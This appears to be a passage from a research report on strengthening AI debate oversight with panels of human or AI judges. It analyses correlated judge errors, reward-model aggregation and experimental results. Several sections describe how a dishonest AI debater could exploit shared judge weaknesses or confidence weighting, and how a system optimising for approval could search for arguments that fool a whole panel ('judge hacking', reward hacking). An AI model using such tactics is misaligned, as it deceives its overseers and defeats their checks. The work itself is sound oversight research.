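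Judges and juries disagree partly because juries are more lenient. In the newer study, judges would have convicted 81 per cent of defendants, while juries convicted 68 per cent. If the only difference were that judges required less proof, no jury would have convicted a defendant whom the judge would have acquitted, but juries did so in 6 per cent of trials. If whatever caused those disagreements caused equally many in the other direction, it would account for 12 of the 25 percentage points of disagreement, and leniency for the other 13. The same calculation attributes 16 of the 22 points in Kalven and Zeisel's data to leniency. Only the remaining disagreement can reflect differences in which arguments judges and juries find persuasive, and some of it is probably noise.

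Eisenberg and colleagues also had judges rate the strength of the prosecution's evidence from 1 to 7. The table groups the trials by that rating.

| Evidence, in the judge's view | Trials | Agreement | Only the judge would convict | Only the jury convicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (1–2) | 26 | 81% | 0 | 5 |
| Medium (3–5) | 149 | 70% | 35 | 10 |
| Strong (6–7) | 113 | 86% | 15 | 1 |

Judges and juries disagreed most when the evidence was neither weak nor strong. In *Liberation Reconsidered*, Farrell and Givelber (2010) describe Kalven and Zeisel's explanation that a close case frees jurors to act on values outside the law. Kalven and Zeisel attributed 34 per cent of disagreements to the facts alone, 21 per cent to values alone and 45 per cent to both. But they had only the judges' opinions of why jurors had decided as they did. Eisenberg and colleagues, who also questioned the jurors,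 found that juries needed stronger evidence to convict than judges did, with little sign that complicated evidence or law explained the disagreements.

If close cases divide people most, a second judge is most likely to differ from the first in a debate over a difficult question. The court figures can't show how much more likely disagreement is in such debates, because they compare one judge with a jury of eight or twelve who have discussed the case. The judge's verdict was also hypothetical, so it had no consequences for the defendant. The agreement rate varied widely by city, from 64 per cent in Washington to 89 per cent in Phoenix, perhaps because prosecutors and defence lawyers in different cities send different kinds of cases to trial.

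### Panels in competitive debating

Debating contests come closer to oversight by debate, since several judges hear the same speeches and the contestants are trying to persuade them. In *Comparing Experienced Judges and Lay Judges*, Eric Barnes reports data from a 2014 tournament for 16 of the world's best teams. In each of the 20 preliminary debates, three experienced judges ranked the four teams and wrote down their rankings before discussing them. Panels of three lay judges did the same after half an hour's instruction. The lay judges were staff and students of the host college with no experience of competitive debating.

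The difference between two rankings of the four teams is the number of pairs of teams, out of six, that they put in opposite order. The three experienced judges never agreed completely before their discussion. The differences between the three pairs of judges added up to an average of 5.9 for experienced panels, 6.5 for lay panels and 8.9 for random rankings. Two experienced judges therefore ordered a given pair of teams the same way about 67 per cent of the time, and two lay judges about 64 per cent. The gap between the experienced and lay panels could be due to chance. After correction for chance, agreement between experienced judges is about 0.34, the same as between judges and juries in the newer court study.

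About 30 per cent of the experienced panels began with what Eric Barnes calls significant or extreme differences. These judges had been chosen for their record at major championships and had just watched the same debate in full, so inexperience and haste are unlikely explanations. Some of the disagreement may arise because close contests are harder to rank, and a tournament for elite teams has many of them.

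Lay and experienced judges may also differ in taste. Five rooms had enough volunteers for two lay panels. In their agreed rankings, the two lay panels differed on the order of 0.8 of the six pairs of teams on average, while lay and experienced panels differed on 1.4. Five rooms are too few for a firm conclusion. Over the whole tournament, the same team would have come first under the lay judges, but two of the four finalists would have finished eighth and ninth. The experienced judges probably recognised most of the debaters, which the lay judges couldn't, so reputation may explain some of these differences.

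Unlike rankings, judges' written reasons sometimes show which argument divided a panel. Wake Forest University's *Judges Ballots 2012* (2012) contains the reasons judges gave after splitting 3–2 over the final of the National Debate Tournament, an American college championship. Northwestern University defended a plan by forecasting the harms it would prevent, such as a war over a pipeline. Georgetown University objected that such chains of cause and effect are a bad way to understand a complex world. Northwestern answered with evidence from de Mesquita, whose models had correctly predicted events in the Middle East.

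Ryan Galloway called this evidence excellent but thought it applied only to the Arab Spring, and voted for Georgetown. David Heidt thought it showed that complex predictions could guide specific policies, and therefore that Northwestern's plan was compatible with Georgetown's way of thinking. He voted for Northwestern, and wrote that without this one piece of evidence the vote would have gone to Georgetown. A third judge, Jarrod Atchison, suspected that the panel had first disagreed about what the vote was meant to decide.

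The same passage, read out in the same speeches, therefore decided the debate for one expert and not for another. A single debate can't show how common this is, and Galloway or Heidt might have voted differently on another day. Galloway also thought that Northwestern had the better evidence and Georgetown the better explanations. Judges can agree on such strengths and still weigh them differently, and Galloway remarked that debates of this kind usually split panels.

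Contestants plan for these differences. Under the rules in FGCCFL's *Mutual Preference Judging*, teams in an American debating league rate judges as good, acceptable or marginal before a tournament, and may reject up to 10 per cent of them outright. UIL's *2025 CX State Judges* (2025), a list for a Texas championship, gives the judges' own ratings of kinds of argument. Judges rate kritiks, which attack the assumptions behind an opponent's case, as Georgetown did, on a scale from "unacceptable" to "acceptable". They also rate how often they vote on the objection that a plan falls outside the set topic.

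A debater who reads such a list knows something much closer to a judge's γ than the judge's age or party, the traits that produced small gains in most tailoring experiments. The lists show that people who argue in front of judges for years expect a winning argument to fail with some of them, but not how much debaters gain from reading the lists. The league's system also makes disagreement harder to observe, because it tends to keep out the judges about whom the two teams disagree most. It assigns a judge whom both teams call marginal ahead of one whom the first team calls good and the second acceptable.

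### Bail rulings on different defendants

In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), Manchanda, Chen and colleagues studied 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. After hearing from a prosecutor and a public defender, a magistrate either releases the defendant on a personal bond, which requires no payment in advance, or demands bail money. The data covered 22,361 cases, each decided by only one magistrate, and the magistrates granted a personal bond in 17.5 per cent of them.

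The researchers fitted decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions, to each magistrate's rulings. The questions were about recorded facts such as age, type of charge and earlier warrants. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a single small tree reproduced at least 85 per cent of the rulings. But trees fitted to one magistrate often predicted another's rulings badly. The trees for Judge 16 were wrong in about 6 per cent of that judge's own cases and much more often in those of Judges 1 and 8. Some pairs were more alike, and the trees for Judge 2 predicted Judge 3's rulings nearly as well as Judge 2's own.

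When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate ruled the same way on both about 76 per cent of the time, while two different magistrates did so only about 55 per cent of the time. Manchanda and colleagues describe the second figure as close to random guessing, but 50 per cent is a doubtful baseline because magistrates refuse a personal bond in most cases. Two rulings drawn at random from the whole collection would match 71 per cent of the time (0.825² + 0.175²), only five points below the rate for a single magistrate. A rate as low as 55 per cent probably means that some magistrates release people far more often than others, or that the matched cases were not typical.

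The trees for two magistrates, Judges 4 and 9, predict different decisions in 94 per cent of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger. The magistrates themselves never ruled on the same defendant.

This evidence suggests that magistrates follow different decision rules, but they could still respond identically to arguments. If one magistrate releases anyone whose risk of reoffending seems below 60 per cent and the other only people below 30, an argument that lowers both their estimates from 50 to 40 per cent changes neither ruling. The trees can't show whether magistrates respond differently to arguments, because they include only facts from court records, not what the lawyers said.

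The analysis also left out many of the cases in which the lawyers' arguments could have mattered most. Before fitting the final trees, the researchers removed the rulings that none of a magistrate's best trees could predict, about 18 per cent of the total. Of the 100 removed rulings they read, some came from badly completed forms or from charges in other counties. Others depended on details that magistrates could learn at the hearing but that weren't in the records, such as how violent an assault had been.

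Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite studies of asylum and immigration cases in which judges differed enormously even though courts had assigned the cases at random. Random assignment gives every judge a similar mix of cases, so large differences in their rulings must come from the judges. But only one judge rules on each case, so nobody can tell whether an argument that failed with that judge would have succeeded with another.

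### One person's change of mind

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, users post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a delta (Δ) and explains why. Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, collected more than 20,000 of these discussions. The deltas identify arguments that changed the minds of real people who had a reason to care about the subject. About 70 per cent of posters in the busier discussions were not persuaded.

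In one discussion, a user argued that people should be free to drive at any speed they find comfortable, as long as they aren't reckless. One reply asked who would define recklessness and how insurers and courts would assign blame. Another pointed out that drivers can't react in time when cars travel at very different speeds. The user gave a delta only to the second reply. It may have been the stronger argument, or the user may have cared more about accidents than lawsuits. A lawyer with the same opinion might have given the delta to the first reply.

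To find out why some replies succeeded, Tan and colleagues paired each successful reply with an unsuccessful one that answered the same post in similar words. A program given only the words of the replies picked the successful one 59.6 per cent of the time, compared with 65.1 per cent for a program given only how much each reply's wording overlapped with the post's. Successful replies shared fewer of the post's content words, such as nouns and verbs, and more of its common words, such as "the" and "of".

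Replies that share few content words with a post may succeed because they contain more new information, which could persuade anyone who held the same opinion for the same reasons. Their success therefore doesn't establish that persuasion depends on the fit between an argument and a person. Each post has only one judge, so an argument's general strength can't be separated from its appeal to that judge. Chance and timing also affect who gets the delta. In discussions with ten or more challengers, the first two were about three times as likely to succeed as the tenth.

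Other readers can award deltas too, but Tan and colleagues counted only those from the original poster. Counting the rest would reveal some other people the reply convinced. It wouldn't show how often a reply that convinced the poster also convinced other readers, because the forum doesn't record which readers were unconvinced or had never shared the poster's opinion.

### What pooled preferences hide

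A delta at least shows who changed their mind, but developers who train a reward model usually combine the raters' votes anonymously. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a vote but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity.

They imagine a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they like replies that mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from poor families. Suppose that 80 per cent of users are rich and prefer replies without this information, while the other 20 per cent are poor and prefer replies with it. A reward model based on the Bradley–Terry formula scores the reply without the information higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. It would do exactly the same if all users were alike and each preferred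 that reply on four occasions out of five:

| | Two groups with fixed preferences | One group that wavers |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the reply without grant information | 80% | 80% |
| Its lead in the reward model | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Two raters agree | 68% | 68% |
| One rater gives the same answer twice | 100% | 68% |

Agreement between raters therefore doesn't show whether a dataset contains two camps with stable, opposing views or raters who often change their own answers. Researchers can tell these apart only by asking the same people twice, as with γ and ε in the rating model.

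Votes also don't measure how much each person cares. If the grant information gives a poor student 10 points of benefit and a rich one 1 point of irritation, including it benefits users by 1.2 points on average (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1), yet the reward model scores the answer higher without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

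With more than two possible replies, the reward model may not even follow the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if raters compare randomly chosen pairs, the model ranks replies by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another reply. Suppose that 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B and B to C, while the other 40 per cent prefer B to C and C to A. Then the replies win this often:

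| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Reply B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Reply C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to either alternative. A system trained with this model will learn to write B, even though a randomly chosen judge would prefer A 60 per cent of the time. Raters in the larger group could prevent this by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40 per cent and put A first.

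Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their ideas on an early public dataset of preferences that Anthropic released in 2022. Raters judged which reply was more helpful and honest in half the comparisons, and which was less harmful in the other half. The pooled data used to train the reward model don't include which instruction a rater followed, so the two instructions have the same effect as two groups of people with different preferences.

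The results give a rough estimate of how often raters agree. A reward model trained on the helpfulness votes predicted 72.6 per cent of new ones. If a fixed guess about a comparison matches a random rater with probability *q*, two raters agree on it with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Averaged over many comparisons, this is at least as high as its value at the average *q*, here 0.726, so two raters would agree at least 60 per cent of the time. They could agree much more often, because some of the model's wrong predictions weren't due to disagreement among raters.

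A second estimate comes from distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose. The reward model gives each reply a range of scores instead of a single one, and the researchers calculate what share of the total variance (*r*²) comes from differences between replies rather than from hidden context. This is the counterpart of ρ in the rating model. If scores follow bell curves, two raters who compare a random pair of replies agree with probability ½ + arcsin(*r*²)/π. The researchers built the method in two versions:

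| Votes used in training | *r*², first version | Implied agreement | *r*², second version | Implied agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 85% | 0.63 | 72% |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 78% | 0.53 | 68% |
| Both, pooled | 0.53 | 68% | 0.41 | 63% |

Both versions show that pooling the two instructions created disagreement, but their values for the same votes differ so much that neither reliably measures the level of agreement. Real raters probably agree less often than the table suggests, because they compare two replies to the same request, which are often closer in quality than a random pair.

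Given jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful reply, a reward model trained on the pooled votes preferred the harmful reply for 25 per cent of prompts, compared with 4 per cent for one trained only on harmlessness votes. The researchers then scored each reply near the bottom of its range, so that a reply lost credit if some raters might strongly object to it. With this scoring, the better version of their method reduced the rate from 25 to 13 per cent and still predicted helpfulness votes almost as well as the ordinary reward model (66 per cent against 68).

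A wide range of scores may mean that a reply pleases some people and not others, but it can also result from careless voting. Identifying who liked the reply would require a record of who cast each vote.

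## How a panel could catch what one judge misses

A panel combines several judges' verdicts on the same case by a stated rule, such as a majority vote. If a false argument convinces only one judge, the others can outvote that judge, but if it exploits a weakness they all have, the panel will accept it too. How much a panel helps therefore depends on how often a false argument that convinces one judge also convinces the others.

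### The Condorcet jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic case for panels in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains the reasoning. Suppose voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same chance of being right, which is above one half, and they are right or wrong independently of one another. The majority then becomes more reliable as the (odd) number of voters grows, and with enough voters it is almost certain to be right.

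Suppose that false arguments fool each of five judges 30 per cent of the time, independently. The majority goes wrong only when an argument fools at least three of them, which happens with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.3)^k(0.7)^{5-k} \approx 0.163$$

The weak point is independence, which keeping the judges apart doesn't guarantee. People who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake for the same reason, perhaps because they heard the same witnesses, learned the same concepts or sat in the same overheated room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such common causes usually make errors coincide, so if one judge is wrong, the others are more likely to have been misled too.

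Now suppose that 20 per cent of the false arguments exploit a shared weakness and fool everybody, while the rest fool each judge independently with probability 12.5 per cent. Each judge is still wrong 30 per cent of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), so a developer who tested the judges one at a time would see no difference. The panels perform very differently:

| Judges on the panel | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, shared weakness |
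|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 23.4% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 21.3% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 20.1% |
| 25 | 1.7% | 20.0% |

With a shared weakness, no panel of any size gets below 20 per cent.

### When everyone reads the same evidence

Dietrich and List (2004) proved in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that even judges with no weakness in common can face such a limit. In Condorcet's model, each juror in effect inspects the crime scene separately and comes back with a new clue, but in a courtroom all the jurors see the same clues. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene, the hair may mislead the whole jury. An observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted to acquit should expect the eleventh to acquit too.

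Dietrich and List define a competent juror as one who is more likely than not to read the evidence as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, its majority comes to match the ideal reading. But even an ideal reading is wrong when the evidence is misleading, so the chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence points to the truth. Suppose that half of all defendants are guilty, and that the evidence is misleading in 10 per cent of cases, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. A unanimous guilty verdict from a thousand jurors still leaves a 10 per cent chance that the defendant is innocent. If proof "beyond reasonable doubt" requires 95 per cent certainty, no jury in this example could meet that standard, however large.

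In a debate, the judges' shared evidence is the transcript. Suppose the 20 per cent in the table came from bad transcripts, such as those in which the honest debater chose poor quotations. Giving each judge a separately generated debate would then make their errors independent and move the panel from the right-hand column to the middle one. If the 20 per cent came from a misconception about the question itself, new transcripts would probably help little.

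Dietrich and List assume that jurors are competent whatever the evidence, but this assumption fails when jurors share a weakness. If a particular transcript fools each reader with probability 60 per cent, the majority of a five-person panel is wrong 68 per cent of the time, and the majority of a 25-person panel is wrong 85 per cent of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general dilemma. Votes are independent only if we hold fixed everything that influences the judges in common, but in some cases those shared influences will lead most judges to the wrong answer. The encyclopedia's solution is to assume only that competence is more often high than low, so that, for example, judges are right 60 per cent of the time in at least as many cases as they are right 40 per cent of the time. Larger panels then do better overall but don't become infallible.

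### How many judges a panel is worth

A panel's accuracy can depend more on how much its judges' errors overlap than on how many judges it has. If three judges are each wrong 30 per cent of the time but no two ever err on the same case, the majority is always right. If exactly two of them err whenever any of them does, the majority is wrong 45 per cent of the time, which is worse than one judge alone.

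The error correlation φ summarises this overlap. Let σ² be the variance of one judge's errors, counting a wrong verdict as 1 and a right one as 0. If every pair of judges has the same φ, the share of an *n*-judge panel that is wrong has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)\phi]$$

With uncorrelated errors it would be σ²/*n*. The panel's average is therefore only as steady as that of a smaller number of independent judges:

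$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\phi}$$

| Error correlation | 5 judges are worth | 25 judges are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |

In the shared-weakness example, two judges are both wrong in 21.25 per cent of cases, which gives a φ of 0.58 and makes five judges worth only 1.5 independent ones. Real panels can be this limited. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small language models beat the best single model by only 0.06 percentage points, because the top models shared most of their mistakes.

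The effective number shows how quickly extra judges stop helping, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is wrong. Suppose 42 per cent of false arguments each have a 71 per cent chance of fooling any given judge, and the other 58 per cent fool nobody. An individual judge is again wrong about 30 per cent of the time, and φ is again about 0.58. But the majority on a panel of five is wrong in 36 per cent of cases, and the majority on a very large panel in 42 per cent. Adding judges makes the result worse because an argument that fools most people wins almost every vote when the panel is large.

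To predict what a panel would do, researchers need to know how many judges each argument fools, not just the average. Suppose that two of ten arguments fool every judge and the other eight fool none. On average, an argument fools a fifth of the judges. The average would be the same if each of the ten arguments fooled a fifth of the judges. A majority vote would stop all ten arguments in the second case, but in the first it would let through the two that fool everyone.

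### Majority, unanimity and confidence

A panel can make two kinds of mistake: accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Requiring more votes to accept a claim makes false acceptances less common but false rejections more common. If an argument for a true claim convinces each of five judges independently with probability 0.8, all five accept it in only 33 per cent of cases (0.8⁵). The table compares the voting rules when arguments for false claims follow each of the patterns above.

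| Votes needed to accept | True claims refused | False accepted, independent errors | False accepted, 20% fool everyone | False accepted, 42% fool most judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 20% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 16% | 21% | 36% |
| 4 of 5 | 26% | 3% | 20% | 23% |
| 5 of 5 | 67% | 0.2% | 20% | 8% |

Requiring a unanimous verdict helps most when a false argument convinces most judges but leaves a few unconvinced. When all the judges share the same weakness, a panel that must be unanimous rejects two thirds of the true claims and stops almost no additional false ones.

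The best rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If true and false claims are equally common and the judges' errors are independent, unanimity is better than a majority only when accepting a false claim is at least 3.8 times as bad as refusing a true one. That threshold falls to 2.2 when 42 per cent of false arguments fool most judges, and rises to 48 when 20 per cent fool everyone.

These figures probably overstate how many true claims a unanimity rule would reject. Suppose that 60 per cent of arguments for true claims convince every judge and the rest convince each judge half the time. Each judge still accepts 80 per cent of them, but all five now accept 61 per cent instead of 33. A developer can also respond to a split vote by running another debate or consulting an expert instead of rejecting the claim. This takes extra labour, and about two thirds of the true claims in the original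 example would need it.

Another approach is to give some judges' votes more weight. If errors are independent and a judge is right with probability *p*, the best weight for that judge's vote is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A judge who is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41, so the first can outvote five judges like the second. Nobody knows *p*, a judge's chance of being right, for a new question, so the panel has to use each judge's stated confidence instead. AISI suggests that developers could also give less weight to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

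Adding weights in this way can count the same evidence several times. If five judges are each 80 per cent sure of an answer, the formula makes the panel 99.9 per cent sure. But if all five rely on the same quotation and have no other evidence, the panel should still be only 80 per cent sure. The post *automated alignment is harder than you think* describes aggregating correlated evidence as a problem that debate and similar methods haven't solved well.

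Confidence weighting gives a dishonest debater another way to win. One judge who is 99 per cent sure has a weight of 4.60, enough to outvote four judges who are each 75 per cent sure of the opposite answer (4 × 1.10). Under a majority rule, the debater must convince three of the five judges, but with confidence weighting it may only need to make one of them almost certain.

### A system that searches for the panel's mistakes

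In all these examples, false arguments turn up at a fixed rate. A system that writes many drafts and keeps the most convincing one can raise that rate. If a fraction *q* of its false arguments would fool the whole panel and it tries *m* of them, the chance that at least one works is

$$1-(1-q)^m$$

If one false argument in 100 fools the whole panel, a system that searches through 300 of them has about a 95 per cent chance of finding one that does. In an ordinary test, the panel would still resist 99 per cent of false arguments. High average accuracy therefore offers little protection against a system that optimises for approval.

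Independent judges make the search much harder. If each judge is wrong 30 per cent of the time and acceptance has to be unanimous, a system needs about 1,230 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of fooling five judges, and about 507,000 for ten. With the 20 per cent shared weakness, 14 attempts are enough for a panel of any size.

A search against a panel also changes which false arguments get through. In the shared-weakness example, two thirds of the arguments that fool one judge exploit the weakness, and the rest work by chance or because they suit that particular judge. Of the arguments that fool all five judges, more than 99.9 per cent exploit the weakness. The panel filters out nearly all the arguments that depend on one person, and those that remain would also fool a new judge.

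No human panel will read 300 drafts of every answer, but a reward model trained on the panel's verdicts can score thousands almost at once, as one did for Sharma and colleagues. The calculation also treats the drafts as independent attempts, while drafts by the same system often resemble each other, which makes a blind search less effective. However, a system in training can do better than a blind search because it learns from its successes.

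An opponent slows this process but doesn't stop it. Kenton and colleagues found that their standard judge became less reliable during training even with a critic. When they weakened the judge but let the system reply to the critic, the judge's reliability started lower and fell at a similar rate. The system was nearly as accurate on new problems as it had been with the standard judge and no reply.

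A panel may protect against optimisation much as an opponent does. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* describes experiments in which AI agents selected parts of an image for a judge. When the judge was fixed, consultancy became less accurate as the agents grew more capable, while debate did not. But debate barely did better than an ensemble that combined the same judge's verdicts on copies of the image with different parts hidden at random. The post concludes that the opponent mostly served to limit reward hacking. When the judges could also learn, debate was about as effective as consultancy.

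### Debates that survive a few human errors

Adding judges doesn't help if every available judge has the same weakness. Irving therefore proposes changing the debate so that an honest debater's case doesn't depend on the human always being right. In these debates, AI systems break a large question into many small ones, and a human answers some of them. Irving assumes only that human answers are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones.

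One AI system, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and another, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob also chooses a rule that picks out at most a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the debate reaches one of these questions, Bob may replace the human's answer with any answer it chooses. If both systems play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when there is an argument that would survive human errors on any set of questions of that size.

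Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1 per cent, so Bob can override ten answers. If Alice's case depends on a single chain of four human answers, Bob overrides one of them and wins. But if she has eleven lines of argument that share no questions, each sufficient on its own, Bob can break only ten and she wins with the eleventh. The debate then relies on a panel of arguments instead of a panel of judges, and it can tolerate mistakes that every human makes, as long as they are rare.

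How rare wrong answers are depends on which questions are counted, and Irving calls his protocol misleading until this is settled. One option is to count the questions people normally receive, but trained debaters may steer people towards the small fraction they get wrong. If they did, Bob would be allowed to override nearly all the answers in the debate, so Alice could prove very little.

The other option is to count the questions that trained debaters actually ask. Developers can observe these questions, but they then have to assume that people rarely answer them wrongly. That assumption is harder to believe if the debaters have learned to look for questions that people get wrong.

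Bob's rule would also be far too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start and asking Cliff about each question. Cliff returns to its saved state for each question, so it can't adjust its answers to what has happened in the debate. Developers can test it on a sample of questions to check it doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would have to work out much of its strategy before the debate began. Irving doesn't know how to build the rule in stages instead, because different branches of a debate can lead to the same questions. He is also unsure how much of the guarantee would hold for debaters with limited computing power.

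In the comments on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε when there are no known right answers to check people against. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give better answers for comparison, although this also requires knowing which distribution of questions to use. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. He concedes that this method isn't amazing, since it sets ε by what still allows useful progress and not by what is safe.

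Panels could help a little with the first method. If two judges disagree on 10 per cent of questions that each have one right answer, at least one judge is wrong on each of those questions, so their average error rate is at least 5 per cent. Their agreement on the rest doesn't put an upper limit on that rate, because both could be wrong about the other 90 per cent.

Wei Dai's other objection is more serious. It considers a debate about whether one particular computer program eventually stops, with the human replaced by an oracle that always knows whether a program will stop. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's possible answers bear on that program, so Bob could override all the relevant ones. Alice could then win only by proving its case without the oracle. Human questions may be similar. If the 1,000 questions in the example became a million, Bob could override 10,000 answers, and few claims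 have 10,001 separate lines of support.

Roger Dearnaley objected that a single error rate is too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or facing a task beyond their skills, and many of those mistakes are more or less random. But someone who manipulates people can produce errors in a chosen direction.

### What the case for juries leaves open

Voudouris, Witte and Akata apply the idea of a jury to debate in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). Judge hacking means exploiting the biases of whoever gives the verdict. In a recursive debate, the systems repeatedly break a claim into smaller ones. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce this risk. It also predicts that a majority vote will preserve any bias that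 most jurors share, however large the jury. Finally, it argues that a jury has to withstand the worst claims a dishonest debater could reach, and that averaging its results over assigned claims doesn't test this.

The paper leaves open how well jurors' confidence tracks their accuracy, how to choose a diverse jury, whether jurors should talk to each other, and whether a jury should include both people and AI systems.

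Choosing a diverse jury is difficult because people with different backgrounds don't necessarily make different mistakes. The ideal jurors would be fooled by different arguments, but *SLMJury* points out that finding them requires knowing which cases each judge gets wrong, and nobody knows this when the system is in use. Khan and colleagues dropped recruits who disagreed with the consensus, which may even reduce diversity because it would also remove anyone who noticed what the others had missed.

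Adding judges also helps with only some of the limits on human supervision. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name five in *AI alignment is a human problem*: biased judgement, contested values, limited attention, limited reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and too little expertise to check the work. Five judges are unlikely to lose concentration at the same moment, so a panel should help with lapses of attention. It helps much less with missing expertise if none of the five could follow the proof. When values are contested, a split vote may not mean that anyone is wrong. Human time is also scarce, and a five-person panel can judge only a fifth as many debates as the same people working separately.

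An AI system on the jury would probably have different blind spots from people, and might notice a contradiction that a tired person overlooks. In the COVID-19 debates, human judges and GPT-4o were right in an estimated 79 per cent of the cases in which they agreed, compared with about 70 per cent for either alone. But a system that writes arguments can test its drafts on a model judge any number of times. After such a search, nearly every argument that reached the human jurors would already have convinced the model, so the model's vote would be little help in judging whether the argument was sound.

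Discussion could do more than any voting rule if the juror who sees the flaw can explain it to the others. In the example where 42 per cent of false arguments each fool a given judge 71 per cent of the time, there is an 82 per cent chance that at least one of five jurors sees through such an argument. If that juror always convinced the rest, the jury would accept only 8 per cent of all false claims, as few as under unanimity, while rejecting fewer true ones. If the juror gave in to the majority instead, the jury would accept 36 per cent of false claims, and its final vote would not show that anyone had disagreed. Recording each juror's verdict before the discussion would at least preserve that dissent.

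## Tests of panels and of rules that require agreement across groups

Researchers have begun to measure how often the members of a panel make the same mistakes. Most of this work uses AI systems as judges because their verdicts cost little to collect. Carro and colleagues also tested panels of people. For several years, the social network X has applied a rule that requires agreement between users who usually disagree.

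### People who read the same debate

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 questions about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and images of black holes. Each question offered a true and a false statement. People could also hold a true or a false general belief about each development, for instance that scientists have or have not achieved controlled nuclear fusion on Earth. Those with the false general belief were more likely to pick the false statements.

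About half of the 507 participants held the true general belief (informed judges) and half the false one (mistaken judges). Each answered a question before and after reading a debate or talking to a consultant.

| Condition | Sample | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, judged alone | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
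| Debate, majority of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, three votes weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Of the 92 people who judged a debate alone, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched from right to wrong. With a consultant, 16 of 80 people switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it, yet their confidence rose more than that of people who judged a debate. People who read about one question and then answered a related one did not do clearly better than guessing.

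Carro and colleagues formed the voting groups after the experiments, by sorting 216 participants into groups of three who had read the same debate and counting the answers they had given before any discussion. The groups' gain of 19.4 points is larger than the 16.3 points for people judging alone, but the groups also included other participants, so comparing the two figures doesn't directly test the effect of voting.

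A better comparison is with the group members' own answers, which improved by 13 points. If each member is right with probability *p* and their errors are unrelated, the majority of three is right with probability

$$M = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

When *p* is near one half, *M* changes one and a half times as fast as *p*, so if the members' errors were unrelated, a gain of 13 points in *p* would produce a gain of 19.4 points in *M*, which is exactly the gain observed. If all three members always made the same mistakes, the group's gain would have been 13 points. But the difference between 13 and 19.4 points is fewer than five groups out of 72, so the match could easily be luck. The evidence for weighting votes by confidence is even weaker, since weighting added only two correct groups after the debate.

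In these groups, several people judged the same transcript, which did not happen in earlier debate experiments. The data are public, and 72 groups of three contain 216 pairs of readers, enough for a first estimate of how much readers agree on individual transcripts.

The groups' accuracy after the debate depended heavily on their members' prior beliefs. Groups with an informed majority were right 83 per cent of the time, and groups with a mistaken majority 42 per cent. The overall figure of 62.5 per cent is the average of the two because there were 36 groups of each kind. The same voting rule would do worse in a population where most people held the false belief.

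Other participants did discuss the debate, in chat rooms of two to four people with a neutral coordinator. After three to ten minutes of discussion, their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent and their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, each person talked with two AI systems that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy went from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, a change that could be due to chance, and confidence rose again.

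Before judges discussed a case, their confidence helped predict whether their verdicts were right. In a pooled sample of debate judges, 61 per cent of all verdicts were right, compared with 74 per cent of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 added only one percentage point of accuracy, and just 28 per cent of verdicts met it. A developer could therefore use confidence to decide which cases need a second look, but should record it before the judges discuss the case.

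### Panels of AI judges

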